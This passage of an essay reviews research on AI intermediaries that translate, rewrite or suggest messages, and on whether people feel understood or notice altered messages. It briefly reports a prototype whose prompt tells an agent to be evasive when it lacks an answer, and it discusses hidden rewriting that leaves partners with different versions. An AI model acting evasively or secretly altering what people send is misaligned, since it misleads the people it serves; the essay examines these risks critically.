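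Mills and Redeker compared 33 pairs of students who received these exposed corrections with 24 pairs who used ordinary chat. They first looked at how the students described positions in the maze. People usually begin this game by naming whatever stands out, such as "the sticking out part", and some pairs end up using coordinates as brief as "5, 7". Coordinates save time, but both people have to agree which corner to start from, whether to begin at zero or one, and whether gaps in the maze count. In their statistical model, the probability of a description using coordinates was 0.34 with exposed corrections and 0.02 without them.

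Earlier studies had found that pairs who used such abstract descriptions also did better at the task. Here they did worse. The pairs with exposed corrections sent about 21% more messages and solved fewer mazes. The odds of solving a given maze were about 61% lower. For a maze that an ordinary pair had an 80% chance of solving, that would mean a chance of about 61%:

- The ordinary pair's odds are 0.80 / 0.20 = 4.
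- The other pair's odds are 4 × 0.39 ≈ 1.56.
- Their chance of solving it is 1.56 / 2.56 ≈ 0.61.

Mills and Redeker suggest several reasons the two results might differ. The deleted text sometimes revealed real uncertainty about counting. For example, one student began counting blocks from the top, then switched to counting from the bottom, so the partner could see that both were possible. The added "umm" may also have made the sender seem less sure or less able, which would encourage the partner to be more careful. But the software exposed typing errors as well as changes of mind, and some messages came out garbled. With a five-minute limit, the extra messages may have kept some pairs from finishing a maze.

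The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the hesitation and the deleted text always appeared together. The estimates for coordinates are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0 to 0.18 for ordinary chat and 0.07 to 0.77 for exposed corrections. Still, the split result shows that evaluating an intermediary on a single measure can mislead. Exposed corrections looked like just a nuisance when judged only by solved mazes, but helpful when judged only by the descriptions.

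#### When trouble is real and when it isn't

Two related experiments changed the questions people asked each other. In the first, the chat program generated fake questions that appeared to come from the student's partner. A student who wrote "Go to 3rd row 2nd column" might get back "row?". Students who received such questions used fewer abstract descriptions and went back to pointing out features like the sticking-out part.

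In *Running Repairs*, Healey, Mills and colleagues (2018) instead made genuine questions sound more serious. When a partner asked "3rd?", the program changed it to "what?", so the student who received it had to work out what was wrong without being told which word had caused the problem. According to Mills and Redeker, these pairs used more abstract descriptions, and their performance didn't measurably change.

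So adding signs of trouble had opposite effects on the descriptions in the two experiments, most likely because the false questions appeared where nobody was confused and the intensified ones appeared where somebody was. A student who works harder to explain a real confusion may discover that they and their partner have been counting from different ends. If there was no confusion, the extra effort only makes the pair doubt a description that was working.

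### What would a polisher take away?

Ordinary chat already hides people's corrections, so these results don't show that hiding repairs in typed messages makes pairs coordinate worse but finish faster. In Mills and Redeker's model, 39% of messages in the first six mazes contained a deletion, and partners using ordinary chat saw none of these deletions. A tool that tidies up spelling before a message is sent removes little that the recipient would otherwise have seen. The students using ordinary chat managed well without seeing the deletions, at least in solving mazes.

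Speech is different because listeners normally hear the corrections. Brennan describes an experiment with instructions such as "Move to the ye- uh, orange square", in which the speaker stops partway through "yellow". Listeners made no more mistakes with these than with fluent instructions. When the researchers replaced the false start and the "uh" with a pause of equal length, listeners took longer to respond to "orange". The hesitation had helped by indicating that the first color was wrong. Listeners chose between only a few shapes on a screen, so the benefit may be smaller in ordinary talk. But a voice tool that deletes hesitations could remove useful information even if it keeps every meaningful word.

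Listeners can also judge from hesitations how far to trust an answer. Brennan gives the example of two people asked who founded the American Red Cross. One says "um" and offers Florence Nightingale with a rising tone. The other, after a shorter wait, correctly says Clara Barton. In experiments with similar questions, answers that came after long delays were more often wrong, particularly if the delay included an "um", and listeners could estimate quite accurately whether the speaker knew the answer. If a system delivered both answers as confident statements, the wrong one would seem as reliable as the right one.

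Removing the partner's questions is likely to do more damage than removing the speaker's own corrections. In the tangram task, matchers asked for more description on more than a third of the first-round placements, about four of the twelve figures for each pair. If a system turned each request into "okay", the director would go on to the next figure while the matcher was still looking for the previous one. Healey and colleagues' results suggest that stronger signs of genuine trouble make people work harder at a shared description. Weaker signs should then make them work less, although the experiment didn't test that. Mills and Redeker also cite a study in which people who communicated through drawings had more difficulty developing abstract representations when they couldn't mark each other's drawings. This supports the idea that feedback matters for more than politeness.

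### When a name doesn't survive translation

An intermediary that translates has good reason to change every word. Yamashita and Ishida (2006), in *翻訳機を介して相互理解を構築するときの難点について*, a short Japanese paper on the difficulty of reaching mutual understanding through machine translation, tested how this affects names. Eight Japanese participants each worked with a Chinese or Korean partner they hadn't met. Each pair matched ten abstract figures over chat, twice in English, which they all knew at a basic level. They then matched a different set twice, each writing in their own language while software translated.

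In the first round, whichever language they used, pairs identified about 20% of the figures with one person simply naming the figure and the other accepting. In the second round, the share rose to about 70% in English but only 40% through translation. Participants using translation benefited much less from having discussed the figures before.

The messages themselves show why. The table gives the share of messages of each kind.

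| Kind of message | English, first round | English, second round | Translated, first round | Translated, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes what the figure looks like | 35% | 15% | 44% | 36% |
| Names the figure | 6% | 31% | 3% | 14% |
| Asks a question or checks | 15% | 9% | 13% | 10% |
| Accepts | 39% | 44% | 36% | 40% |
| Reports not understanding | 2% | 0% | 3% | 1% |

In English, people switched from describing the figures to naming them, but through translation they mostly kept describing them. Yamashita and Ishida had expected this because the partners never share the same words and the software may translate an expression differently from one message to the next.

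Translation can make it hard to tell whether two people share a name for something. In an invented example, a Japanese director calls a figure "the monk", which the software translates for her Korean partner as "the priest". He repeats "the priest?" to check, and she receives the Japanese for "the minister?" She can't tell whether he is confirming her name for the figure, suggesting another name or looking at another figure. Without translation, repeating her word would at least show that he had heard it. Here it doesn't, because translating the word into Korean and back doesn't restore the original.

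Shortening a description can cause a similar problem. The director might first write "a monk kneeling in prayer", which the software translates well because "kneeling in prayer" makes the meaning of "monk" clear. In the next round she writes just "the monk", and without that context the software translates it with a different Korean term, so her partner sees a name he hasn't seen before.

The participants adapted sensibly to translation by reusing phrases that had already got through, which was safer than trying better ones that might not. In the second round, 80% of the references made through translation either repeated the wording that had worked before or kept only a distinctive fragment of it, compared with 39% in English. Only 14% replaced a long description with a short one that kept its overall meaning, compared with 50% in English.

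Eight pairs are limited evidence, particularly because they all did the English rounds first. Practice should have helped them with translation, but they may also have been tired by then. The paper reports how pairs reached agreement but gives no count of wrongly matched figures, so it shows that common ground took more effort to build with translation, but not that the partners ended up with false common ground.

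#### No more questions than usual

People did not ask more questions through translation, although Yamashita and Ishida had also expected odd sentences to make them doubt their understanding and ask more. Questions and checks made up 13% of messages in the first translated round and 15% in the first English round. Acceptances were almost as common through translation as in English.

This matters for the prediction about Ann and Ben, which depends partly on people failing to start repairs. A person can know that a machine is translating, see clumsy sentences, and still ask for clarification no more often than usual. But the participants also added descriptions, which may have prevented some misunderstandings before anybody needed to ask.

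A reply can also look relevant when the person has understood only part of a message. *Analyzing Misconceptions in Multilingual Computer-Mediated Communication* (Yamashita and Ishida, 2005), an earlier comparison of conversations with and without translation, reports that people answering translated messages tended to respond to a short phrase and to have trouble with the wording. Both tendencies appeared to be connected with misconceptions. Suppose Ann writes that she could host, but only if nobody else can. If Ben answers only the first half, his reply will still seem to fit.

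#### Three people, three versions

Shared reference is harder to establish in a group. Yamashita, Inaba and colleagues (2009), in *Difficulties in establishing common ground in multiparty groups using machine translation*, compared how groups of three, with one person each from China, Korea and Japan, identified things in English and through translation. They concluded that listeners have to establish common ground with each other as well as with the speaker. It also seems important that each listener can follow what happens between the speaker and the other listener.

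In an ordinary conversation, listeners get much of this without extra effort. If one asks "which arm?", the other learns that the description was unclear and hears the answer. With translation, the Korean listener's question may concern a word that appeared only in the Korean version. The Chinese listener can't tell whether her own version has the same problem, and the answer may make no sense to her. If the Korean listener says "got it", the Chinese listener learns even less, because she doesn't know what he understood.

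The same thing could happen within one language if an assistant rewrote the messages in a family chat to suit each member's taste. Three people might think they had agreed on a plan when each had read a different one.

### Have newer translators solved the problem?

These experiments are about twenty years old, and translation has improved enormously since then, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current products. But a system may still translate each sentence well without keeping the same name for the same thing throughout a conversation.

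*MQM-Chat* (2024) describes a way to measure the difference. People marked the errors that five systems, including GPT-4, LLaMA3 and DeepL, made when translating Chinese and Japanese chats into English. The scheme has seven kinds of error, three of them specific to chat. One of those three is inconsistency within a dialogue, which covers the kind of fault that Yamashita and Ishida blamed for the trouble with names. The scheme is more useful than the scores because GPT-4 is now several generations old.

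Translation quality also still differs by direction. One language model that translated Japanese and English dialogues generally conveyed the meaning adequately both ways, but it repeatedly scored better into English than into Japanese. An echo is translated in both directions, so the weaker direction limits the echo's usefulness as a check.

Unlike the older software, a language model can read the whole conversation before it translates the next message. A designer could have it keep a list of the terms that a pair has agreed on and use them every time. That would address the cause of the trouble and should let people shorten their descriptions again. Accuracy scores can't show whether it works, so researchers would need to repeat the figure-matching task over several rounds and count the words that pairs need and the figures they get wrong.

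Better translation might help less than one would hope. In *Machine Translation Effect on Communication*, Yasuoka Jensen and Bjørn studied people using a multilingual system in practice and found that translation quality mattered less to communication than they had expected. Fluent mistranslations are also harder to notice than awkward ones, because the wording gives the reader no reason to suspect an error. Translating the message back into the sender's language can catch some of these errors, although the second translation may add its own.

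### Suggested replies in a matching task

Suggested replies give the people talking more control. Hannah Mieczkowski and colleagues tested them in 2021 by giving pairs Google's suggestions during a text-based matching task. The suggestions leaned towards positive language. The researchers found mixed evidence that AI-generated language could make partners less socially attractive to each other.

The risk here is that the software makes some replies easier than others, rather than a hidden mismatch, since both partners see the same words. A matcher who half understands a description can tap "Got it!" but has to type "Is that the one with two arms or the one with its leg up?" Some will probably tap to save effort, and the director will assume they understood.

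Suggestions can also affect the names people use. In Brennan's experiments, a simulated computer partner was designed to use different terms from the ones people had introduced. People tended to adopt its terms, even though it had apparently understood theirs. If an assistant keeps offering "the kneeling figure" to two people who have been saying "the monk", they may well adopt it. This does little harm when both see the change and know which figure the new name refers to. It is more serious if the assistant has misunderstood "the monk" and offers a name that fits a different picture better.

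### An interpreter can ask what you meant

Human interpreters also change every word, yet people rely on them in hospitals and courts. The linguist Brad Davidson proposed a model of interpreted conversation in 2002 that helps explain why. In his model, the interpreter helps build common ground and can ask for clarification and establish understanding with each side.

Suppose a patient tells an interpreter that the pain is "on the side". The interpreter can ask which side before speaking to the doctor, and can check what the doctor means by a reply before relaying it to the patient. Each half of the exchange has its own presentation and acceptance, so the interpreter can repair a problem before passing it on. This takes more turns than a direct conversation, and much longer than using a machine that translates whatever it receives.

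It also creates a risk that the doctor and the patient will misunderstand each other, even if each of them and the interpreter understand each other perfectly. If the patient hesitated before choosing a side, the doctor may need to know that. An interpreter who sorts out the hesitation privately and reports only "the left side" hides it from the doctor, as a rewriting system hides a sender's hesitation when it drops an "I suppose".

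*It Couldn't Help But Overhear* gives a reason to doubt that a language model can do what the interpreter does. A model trained on finished transcripts is in the position of an overhearer, because it learns from the questions people asked but had no part in working out what they meant. The paper therefore emphasizes the limits of using such records to learn when to ask for clarification. This argument is about one way of training models, and it doesn't show that a current model can't ask a useful question when a designer instructs it to.

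Design seems to be the bigger obstacle for the products described earlier. Most of them offer or deliver a new version without first asking the sender what she meant. The prototype that Aoyama and colleagues built is worse, since its prompt tells the agent to be evasive when it lacks an answer, whereas an interpreter would go and ask.

A model that asks clarifying questions still has to decide when to handle a question itself and when to pass it on. When the tangram matcher said "Putting a shoe on?", an intermediary could have answered from the director's earlier messages, asked the director privately, or passed the question on unchanged. Answering would be fastest, but the model might be wrong about the figure, and the director would never learn that her description had been unclear. Asking her privately would fix the description, but she would hear how the matcher had understood it only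 if the model passed on his own words.

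## Does rewriting make people feel understood, and is the feeling accurate?

Outside a matching task, people usually have to rely on how well understood they feel. Psychologists call this feeling "felt understanding" and measure it with questionnaires. Actual understanding is how closely the recipient's interpretation of a message matches what the sender meant.

Software that rewords messages can make people feel better understood, at least briefly. Studies that didn't involve AI show that this feeling is often a poor guide to actual understanding. No trial found so far has measured both felt and actual understanding while software rewrote messages between two people.

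### An argument about guns, with help

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, measured felt understanding most directly. In October 2022 they recruited 1,574 Americans and paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who wanted them unchanged or loosened, to discuss the subject by text. In a randomly chosen half of the pairs, one person had help from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

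When that person first wrote a message of more than four words, GPT-3 offered three new versions before it was sent. It did this again on every other turn, whatever the message was like. One version restated the partner's main point, one acknowledged the partner's right to a different view ("I can see you care a lot about this issue"), and one was more polite. The sender could choose any version, edit it or keep the original, so this was sender-approved rewriting. People accepted about two thirds of the suggestions.

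Afterwards everyone rated the conversation on five items, including whether they felt "heard and understood" by their partner. Another four items measured what Argyle and colleagues call democratic reciprocity, the willingness to respect political opponents and hear them out.

The assistant mainly benefited the person its user was talking to. People whose partner had received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted chats, and scored 2.5 points higher on reciprocity. The reciprocity gain was about 6 points when the partner had received all four planned suggestions. People who used the assistant gained about as much in reciprocity as the people they talked to, but didn't rate the conversation any higher. That makes sense, because the suggestions aimed to make the other person feel understood, and nobody was improving the replies.

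Neither side's views on gun policy changed more than in unassisted chats. The researchers found no lasting effect when they contacted people again nearly three months later. The gains were small, but Argyle and colleagues point out that they are comparable to those of human-led programs, and software can reach far more people.

The researchers also found that the new versions stayed on topic, but two messages on the same topic can mean different things. "We need background checks" and "I see your point, though some checks might help" are both about background checks. The accepted versions contained more hedges and more expressions of agreement than the originals, so some senders may have seemed more open to persuasion than they were.

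#### Who did the understanding?

A paraphrase normally shows that the person who wrote it has understood, but here GPT-3 wrote it. Suppose a woman writes that the police take half an hour to reach her farm. Her conversation partner types "We still need background checks", and GPT-3 offers a version that begins "It sounds as if you'd feel unsafe without a gun, with help so far away."

He may understand her better if he reads the suggested message and thinks about it, but if he taps it just to get on with the chat, she receives the same sentence and has the same reason to feel understood. The questionnaire measured how she felt, so it can't distinguish the two cases. To do that, the researchers would have had to ask him what she thinks and why.

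In the dinner example, the assistant changed Ben's replies. The theory predicts that such changes can make Ann more confident that Ben has understood her even when he hasn't. The experiment supports the first part of that prediction, because people felt better understood, but it doesn't establish whether they actually were better understood.

### Friendlier replies and closer partners

An earlier experiment measured liking instead. Hohenstein, DiFranzo and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, paired 438 workers from the online job platform Mechanical Turk. Each pair had to agree on the three best ways for the platform to handle unfairly rejected work. Depending on the pair, both partners, one or neither could tap to send short replies generated by Google's software, and these replies made up 14.3% of the messages.

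Because the suggestions were shown to randomly assigned people, the researchers could estimate the effect of using them. The more suggestions a person used, the more cooperative their partner found them and the closer the partner felt to them. But people who suspected their partner of using suggested replies rated that partner as less cooperative and felt less close. These suspicions were only weakly correlated with actual use, at 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.

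The causation behind the finding about suspicion could run the other way, since somebody who found a partner curt or evasive might conclude that software had been writing the replies. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) avoids this problem by telling readers that AI had helped to write parts of some messages. Readers regarded the labelled messages as a weaker guide to the sender's moral character. The researchers had expected the label to make thanks and apologies seem colder, but not bragging or blaming. An apology is supposed to show that the sender is sorry, and it is weaker evidence of that if software may have written the words of regret.

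Hohenstein and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 299 pairs, to test how the tone of suggested replies affects conversations. One version of the app offered only positive replies, such as "I can't agree more", picked at random from a list regardless of what the partner had written. Conversations were more positive when the app offered these replies or Google's than when it offered negative replies or none.

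So software can make a conversation warmer with phrases unrelated to its content. A person still had to tap "I can't agree more", and may have meant it, but an observer can infer very little from a chat's warmth about whether the two people understood each other. The first experiment measured cooperation and closeness as the partners saw them, and the second measured tone. Neither outcome measures actual understanding, since people can feel close to somebody who has no idea what they mean. Liking someone is also different from feeling understood by them.

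### Help with speaking or help with relating

Both experiments used software that is now old. In *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) used the newer GPT-4o and let people choose whom to talk to. They put 557 people into 60 sessions, each split into small groups that discussed a controversial political topic. In each of four rounds, people talked for three minutes and could then stay, join another group or start a new one.

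In a third of the sessions, people wrote everything themselves. In another third, GPT-4o suggested messages that expressed the person's own opinion, and it had instructions to reinforce that opinion "even if it is divisive". In the rest, the model also knew the other group members' opinions and had instructions to "acknowledge others' points, find common ground, and use a cooperative tone". Huq and colleagues call the first kind of help individual and the second relational.

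The main measure was the correlation between the opinions of people who shared a group, which would be 1 if everyone were grouped only with people who agreed with them. With relational help, the correlation fell by 0.135 over the four rounds, so people ended up in groups with more mixed opinions. With no help, it stayed level or rose slightly. Individual help made no significant difference to the correlation, but it widened the gap in opinion between groups.

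Tone seems to explain part of this. People's messages had an average positivity of 0.11 without help and 0.25 with relational help, on a scale from −1 to 1. Without help, people also wrote less positively the more they disagreed with the rest of their group. Relational help removed most of that decline.

To test whether people only needed a reminder to be considerate, the researchers ran 20 more sessions in 2026, in which 154 people saw the relational advice on the screen but got no suggested messages. Their tone improved a little, but their groups became no more mixed than groups that had no help. This comparison is less reliable than the original one because these sessions took place later.

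We don't know what the people in these groups understood. The researchers measured tone, the number of messages and the choice of group, and they acknowledge that these measures give little insight into how people interpreted the suggestions or why they stayed. People left 96% of the AI suggestions they sent unedited. One relational suggestion, written for a discussion of immigration, put children's safety first but added that "supporting migrants can enrich our community". A reader can't tell whether the second half is the sender's own opinion, a concession to somebody else in the group, or just something GPT-4o generated.

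### What calmer wording could do for understanding

These results can be read as evidence that rewriting helps people build common ground. Two people can't build it if one of them has left the conversation, and an insult can distract the other person from the point. In Huq and colleagues' experiment, relational help kept people in contact with others who disagreed with them. In Argyle and colleagues' chats, the effects were largest for the pairs who disagreed most at the start. Both partners also became more willing to imagine the other side's perspective. People who bring that willingness to their next argument may ask better questions and reach a more accurate understanding.

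Rewording could make people's sense of being understood more accurate. People often understand a friend's trouble but send a reply that doesn't show it. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) analyzed 16,975 messages from 968 people who were trying to support a conversation partner played by a language model. Feeling empathy and expressing it were largely separate. A short session of AI coaching led people to do more to show that they had understood, and to do less changing the subject to themselves or giving unsolicited advice. If Ben understands Ann but sounds dismissive, she will underestimate how well he understands her, and a better-worded reply corrects her mistake.

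Coaching has an advantage over rewriting here, because Ben still has to find the words himself. The same is largely true of people who ask a model how to handle a difficult conversation and then write their own message. In *From Content to Strategy* (2026), users of such advice said it calmed them down and kept conflicts from escalating, and many thought it had made them more empathetic. These findings are based on the users' own accounts, and the study did not ask their partners.

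Feeling understood can also strengthen a relationship when the partner's understanding hasn't improved. *On Creating Deeper Relationship Bonds* reports four studies of couples and friends, in which people who felt more understood identified more strongly with the relationship. Two of the studies were experiments that used recall and visualization exercises to change how understood people felt, and these exercises can't have taught the partner anything.

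The evidence that calmer wording keeps people talking is weaker than it first looks. Only 44% of the people in the gun experiment were in chats that ran to the planned length. The analysis depends on the assumption that the rephrasing didn't influence who stayed, which the researchers' checks supported. In the group experiment, people with AI help sent up to 38% more messages, but they wrote about 24% fewer themselves. About a third of participants left their group after each round, with or without help, though the help changed which groups they joined.

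*Lost Before Translation* (2026) provides evidence that rewriting doesn't always make people feel that they understand the writer. Researchers passed texts through long chains of language models, each rewriting the last one's version. They then showed readers a highly emotional post in its original form and after about a hundred rewrites. On a scale from 1 to 7, readers' average rating of how well they understood the writer's feelings fell from 5.14 to 4.57, and their rating of how genuine the post felt fell from 6.02 to 4.74. Messaging apps don't rewrite a post a hundred times, so the size of the drop means little for everyday use. GPT-3's suggestions were written to show interest in the other person, which may matter more than smoothness.

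### How often people are wrong about being understood

Rewriting is a worry because people often can't tell when they have been understood, even without AI. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, asked people to say ambiguous sentences aloud while trying to convey one meaning. In "Angela shot the man with the gun", for example, either Angela or the man may have had the gun. The speakers knew the sentences were ambiguous but thought their intonation would make the meaning clear.

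The University of Chicago's report of the study, Schonwlad's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, gives the figures for 40 pairs. Listeners misunderstood 39% of the sentences. Speakers thought they had got through in 46% of the cases where they hadn't, and thought they had failed in 12% of the cases where they had succeeded. (The report describes the 46% as the share of apparent successes that were really failures, but that can't be squared with the other two figures.) For 100 sentences, this works out as follows:

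- Listeners understood 61, and speakers recognized 54 of these successes.
- Listeners misunderstood 39, and speakers took 18 of these failures for successes.
- Speakers therefore thought they had been understood 72 times, and were wrong 18 times, or in a quarter of the cases.

Listeners were no better at judging than speakers. They were just as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood, so asking them "Did you get that?" would have achieved little. People who knew what the speaker meant but only heard a recording didn't systematically overestimate how well listeners understood. The overestimation therefore seems to come from being the speaker, which fits the egocentric account of conversation.

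A quarter is probably too high for everyday talk, where the surrounding conversation usually makes it clear who had the gun. But tone is often ambiguous in writing, and the same bias appears there. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger et al., 2005) reports five experiments in which people overestimated how well they could communicate over email. Writers "hear" a sentence in the tone they intend, such as the sigh in Ann's "I suppose I could host", and have trouble imagining how it reads to somebody who can't hear that tone.

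Kruger's result can be used to argue both for and against rewriting. A tool could express Ann's sigh in plain words, but if it removed the sigh, she would be just as sure that Ben had noticed it, because her confidence doesn't depend on what he reads.

The gap can be much larger. *Illusions of understanding*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes an experiment by Lau and colleagues with ambiguous Chinese phrases. Chinese listeners thought they had identified the intended meaning 85% of the time, and the speakers thought the listeners had done so 70% of the time. The listeners were actually right 44% of the time. American listeners who knew no Chinese also overestimated their understanding when they heard recordings of the same speakers and chose between English versions of the meanings.

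Familiarity makes people overestimate their understanding more. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italians overestimated how well they understood a speaker's intent more when they listened to Spanish than when they listened to a Chinese dialect. Native Mandarin speakers overestimated more with the Chinese dialect. Both groups were more confident with the language closer to their own, and the added confidence accounted for the added error. A message rewritten in clear, friendly English might have a similar effect, since nothing in it feels foreign. This is a guess, because the experiment used speech in languages the listeners didn't know.

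People also make these mistakes when a lot is at stake. In one study of hospital handovers, the intern going off duty named the most important piece of information about each patient. For 60% of the patients, the intern coming on duty didn't regard it as the most important, though both interns thought the handover had gone well.

### Feeling understood in a marriage

Strangers have little information to help them interpret each other's ambiguous sentences, so we might expect married people to do better. Pollmann and Finkenauer tested this in *Investigating the role of two types of understanding in relationship well-being* (2009) with 199 newlywed couples, nearly all Dutch, who had been together for almost six years on average. Husbands and wives separately filled in long questionnaires shortly after the wedding and again about nine months later.

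Partners in couples rated how well understood they felt, using statements such as "My partner understands me well". To measure accuracy, the researchers had each person describe their own traits, preferences and behavior, then their partner's, and compared each self-description with the partner's description of that person. The two measures were unrelated. People who felt well understood were known no more accurately by their partners than other people were. Feeling understood was associated with a happier relationship, but being known accurately was not.

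Other research finds a loose connection between feeling understood and being understood. A review by Reis, Lemay and Finkenauer (2017), *Toward understanding understanding*, concludes that the two are "only modestly related." *Feeling known predicts relationship satisfaction* (2024) likewise notes that what partners believe they know about each other often fails to predict what they do know. Accuracy may also matter more to happiness than it did for the newlyweds. According to *Messenger-based assessment of empathic accuracy in couples' smartphone communication*, pooled results show a weak but robust link between satisfaction and the ability to read a partner's momentary feelings.

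The kind of knowledge partners have about each other seems to matter. Pollmann and Finkenauer describe a study in which wives who knew their husbands' concrete traits, such as punctuality, were less likely to be divorced four years later. In other studies, researchers filmed couples talking and then asked each partner what the other had been thinking. The more accurately people guessed their partner's negative thoughts about the relationship, the less close they felt.

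That last result bears on tone filters, because software that removes irritation from a message hides the kind of thought that makes partners feel distant when they recognize it. The same edit could therefore make a couple feel closer and understand each other less. Some couples might welcome that, especially if the irritation came from a passing bad mood. It would not be worth it if the irritation came from a problem that was going to get worse.

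Marriage research can't show whether someone understood a particular message, however. People can know their spouse's character well and still misread a text such as "fine, whatever you want." But in studies of messages, as in studies of marriage, a questionnaire about feeling understood can't replace a test of understanding.

### The missing comparison

Trials of AI rewriting have measured whether people feel understood, how much they like each other, the tone of their messages and whose company they choose. Most research on whether feeling understood is accurate has not involved AI. The experiments on guns, rejected work and group discussion also tested a milder form of rewriting, in which the sender chose every message that went out. Grounding theory predicts the most trouble when rewriting is hidden and autonomous, but no study has measured whether people feel understood under those conditions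 or whether that feeling is accurate.

An experiment to fill this gap would randomly assign pairs to ordinary chat, sender-approved rewriting or hidden rewriting in both directions, and explain the deception to everyone afterwards. It would need a measure of understanding that doesn't depend on anyone's impression. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* describes one that psychologists already have. Two people talk on camera. Each then watches the recording alone, writes down what they were thinking and feeling at certain moments, and guesses what the other wrote. Independent raters score how well the guesses match.

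For a text version, the method would have to change so that Ann and Ben each go through their own transcript, because hidden rewriting leaves them with different ones. It would also be better to ask Ann what she means as she sends a message, before Ben's answer can affect her memory of it. She would then rate how well he had understood, and he would say what he took her to mean.

Researchers could add a simpler version to existing study designs with little extra work. The people who argued about guns had already stated their position in a survey, so the researchers could have asked each partner to describe the other's position and reasons. The Mechanical Turk workers could have separately written down the three changes they thought they had agreed on.

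Average scores wouldn't be enough. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* also describes a model that separates two ways in which a judgment can be off. One is bias, the tendency to rate too high or too low overall. The other is tracking, how far the judgment rises and falls with the truth. In its simplest form, with *F* for how understood Ann feels and *U* for how much Ben understood:

*F* = *a* + *bU*

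A higher *a* raises all of Ann's ratings equally, while *b* measures how closely her ratings track Ben's understanding. The invented figures below, on a scale from 0 to 100, show why the difference between *a* and *b* matters. Ben's understanding is the same in every column, and only Ann's feeling changes.

| | Ben's understanding | Ann's rating, no rewriting | Ann's rating, all replies a little warmer | Ann's rating, signs of trouble removed |
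|---|---|---|---|---|
| A conversation that went badly | 40 | 50 | 60 | 75 |
| A conversation that went well | 90 | 85 | 95 | 85 |
| Average | 65 | 67.5 | 77.5 | 80 |
| Tracking (*b*) | | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Both kinds of rewriting raise Ann's average rating by 10 points or more, so a company that surveyed its users would count both as a success. When the software makes replies warmer, she is too optimistic, but she still rates the bad conversation 35 points below the good one, so she knows which to go back to. When it removes the signs of trouble, the difference shrinks to 10 points, and she may well go back to neither.

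## Do people notice when messages have been altered?

The misunderstanding between Ann and Ben lasts only until one of them notices that something doesn't fit, but people don't always notice. In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, Galantucci and Roberts (2014) had people chat in a laboratory with a partner who suddenly started talking as if to somebody else about another subject. More than a third of the people this happened to said that it hadn't. The researchers also asked 20 students and professors to imagine the same situation, and all 20 thought the person would notice.

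### Two conversations, crossed

Pairs of students who didn't know each other sat in separate rooms and chatted by text for 15 minutes. Each student saw the same cartoon of five famous people, but with different colors, and the pair had to find the differences. Meanwhile, a second pair, whom they knew nothing about, did the same with another cartoon. Four times, the software switched partners for 30 seconds, so each student exchanged messages with someone from the other pair. The software still labeled every incoming message "Partner".

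*Surprising blindness to conversational incoherence in both instant messaging and face-to-face speech* (Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci, 2016) reproduces messages from one of these switches. A student had just asked about a blonde woman in the cartoon and received a message about a butterfly, followed by "yeah i know i swear we just got here", which a stranger had written about how fast the time was going. The student replied "i know". In the other pair, someone received the remark "she looks like a singer" and asked who did. The switch had ended by then, so the question went to the real partner, who had never mentioned a singer and started talking about a castle in the background.

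Afterwards the researchers told the students that half of the participants had received some messages meant for another person, and offered them $3 for guessing correctly whether they had. The researchers dropped one student whose answers contradicted each other. Of the other 19, 11 said they had received such messages. A second group had the looser task of discussing which of the famous people they would most and least like to spend a day with. In that group, 10 of the 15 students with consistent answers said they had received such messages.

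Some of these students were probably guessing. The researchers also ran 20 people through the same chats without any switches, and 6 of them still said that they had received a stranger's messages. People who sign up for psychology experiments tend to suspect a trick. A rough correction is possible if we count everyone, including the students the researchers dropped. In all, 26 of 40, or 65%, said yes. If 30% of those who noticed nothing also said yes, the share *d* who really noticed follows from:

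0.65 = *d* + 0.30 × (1 − *d*), so *d* = 0.50

So only about half really noticed, though the 30% comes from just 20 people and could easily be off.

Four outside judges recognized most of the crossed chats from their transcripts, misclassifying only 1 of 20 from the first task and 4 of 20 from the second. The judges knew about the switches and could take as long as they liked. The students saw the same words, but they were also typing, looking at a cartoon and trying to get on with a stranger, and they had no particular reason to be suspicious.

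### One message that can't be right

A crossed message might fit the conversation by chance, so the researchers also tried messages that could not fit. In Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci (2016), *(In)sensitivity to incoherence in human communication*, the software replaced one message from each student with a fake. Students discussing photos of six historical figures might read "of these six Oprahs kind of an icon for women like me", although Oprah was not one of the six. In another version, the famous person was in the photos, but the message gave its supposed sender the wrong gender. The two students had sat opposite each other a few minutes earlier. Of the 68 people whose answers the researchers analyzed, 26 failed to notice the fake message.

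The researchers then told everyone that there had been a fake message and asked them to find it in the transcript. Of the 79 people who tried, 25 picked a line more than three lines away from the right one. But 12 of the 26 people who had just said that their conversation was normal found the fake once they had a reason to look. Suspicion could also mislead people. One student had guessed that there was a fake because of a genuine message in which his partner mentioned watching the film *Inglourious Basterds*.

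The same team then tried it in speech. Thirty students each chatted face to face with someone secretly working for the researchers, about questions such as whether they would rather be color blind or unable to understand puns. At least eight minutes in, while the student was silent, this person clearly said, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." The linguist Noam Chomsky invented this as an example of a grammatical sentence that makes no sense. A minute later an experimenter stopped the conversation. Only 10 of the 30 students said they had heard a nonsensical sentence, and only one of those 10 could pick it out of a list. Roberts and colleagues think the other nine had forgotten it, but some may have guessed. The 20 who said they had not heard a nonsensical sentence rated their confidence at 8.8 out of 10 on average.

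### Why people let oddities pass

Listeners normally assume that a remark is relevant and look for a reading that makes it so. This habit helps people understand hints and half-finished sentences, but it also helps them explain away remarks that don't belong. For example, someone who arrived at a laboratory ten minutes ago can make some sense of "We just got here" even if it doesn't fit the conversation.

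Asking what someone means is also awkward, because "What are you talking about?" suggests that they are talking nonsense, and much small talk is more about getting along than exchanging facts. That might explain why people did worst face to face, where the pressure to be pleasant is greatest. But the comparison is loose, because the spoken experiment also used a different task and a different kind of oddity.

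A questionnaire can't fully separate people who never noticed a change from people who noticed it, dismissed it and forgot. The difference matters little to Ann, because Ben doesn't ask her a question in either case.

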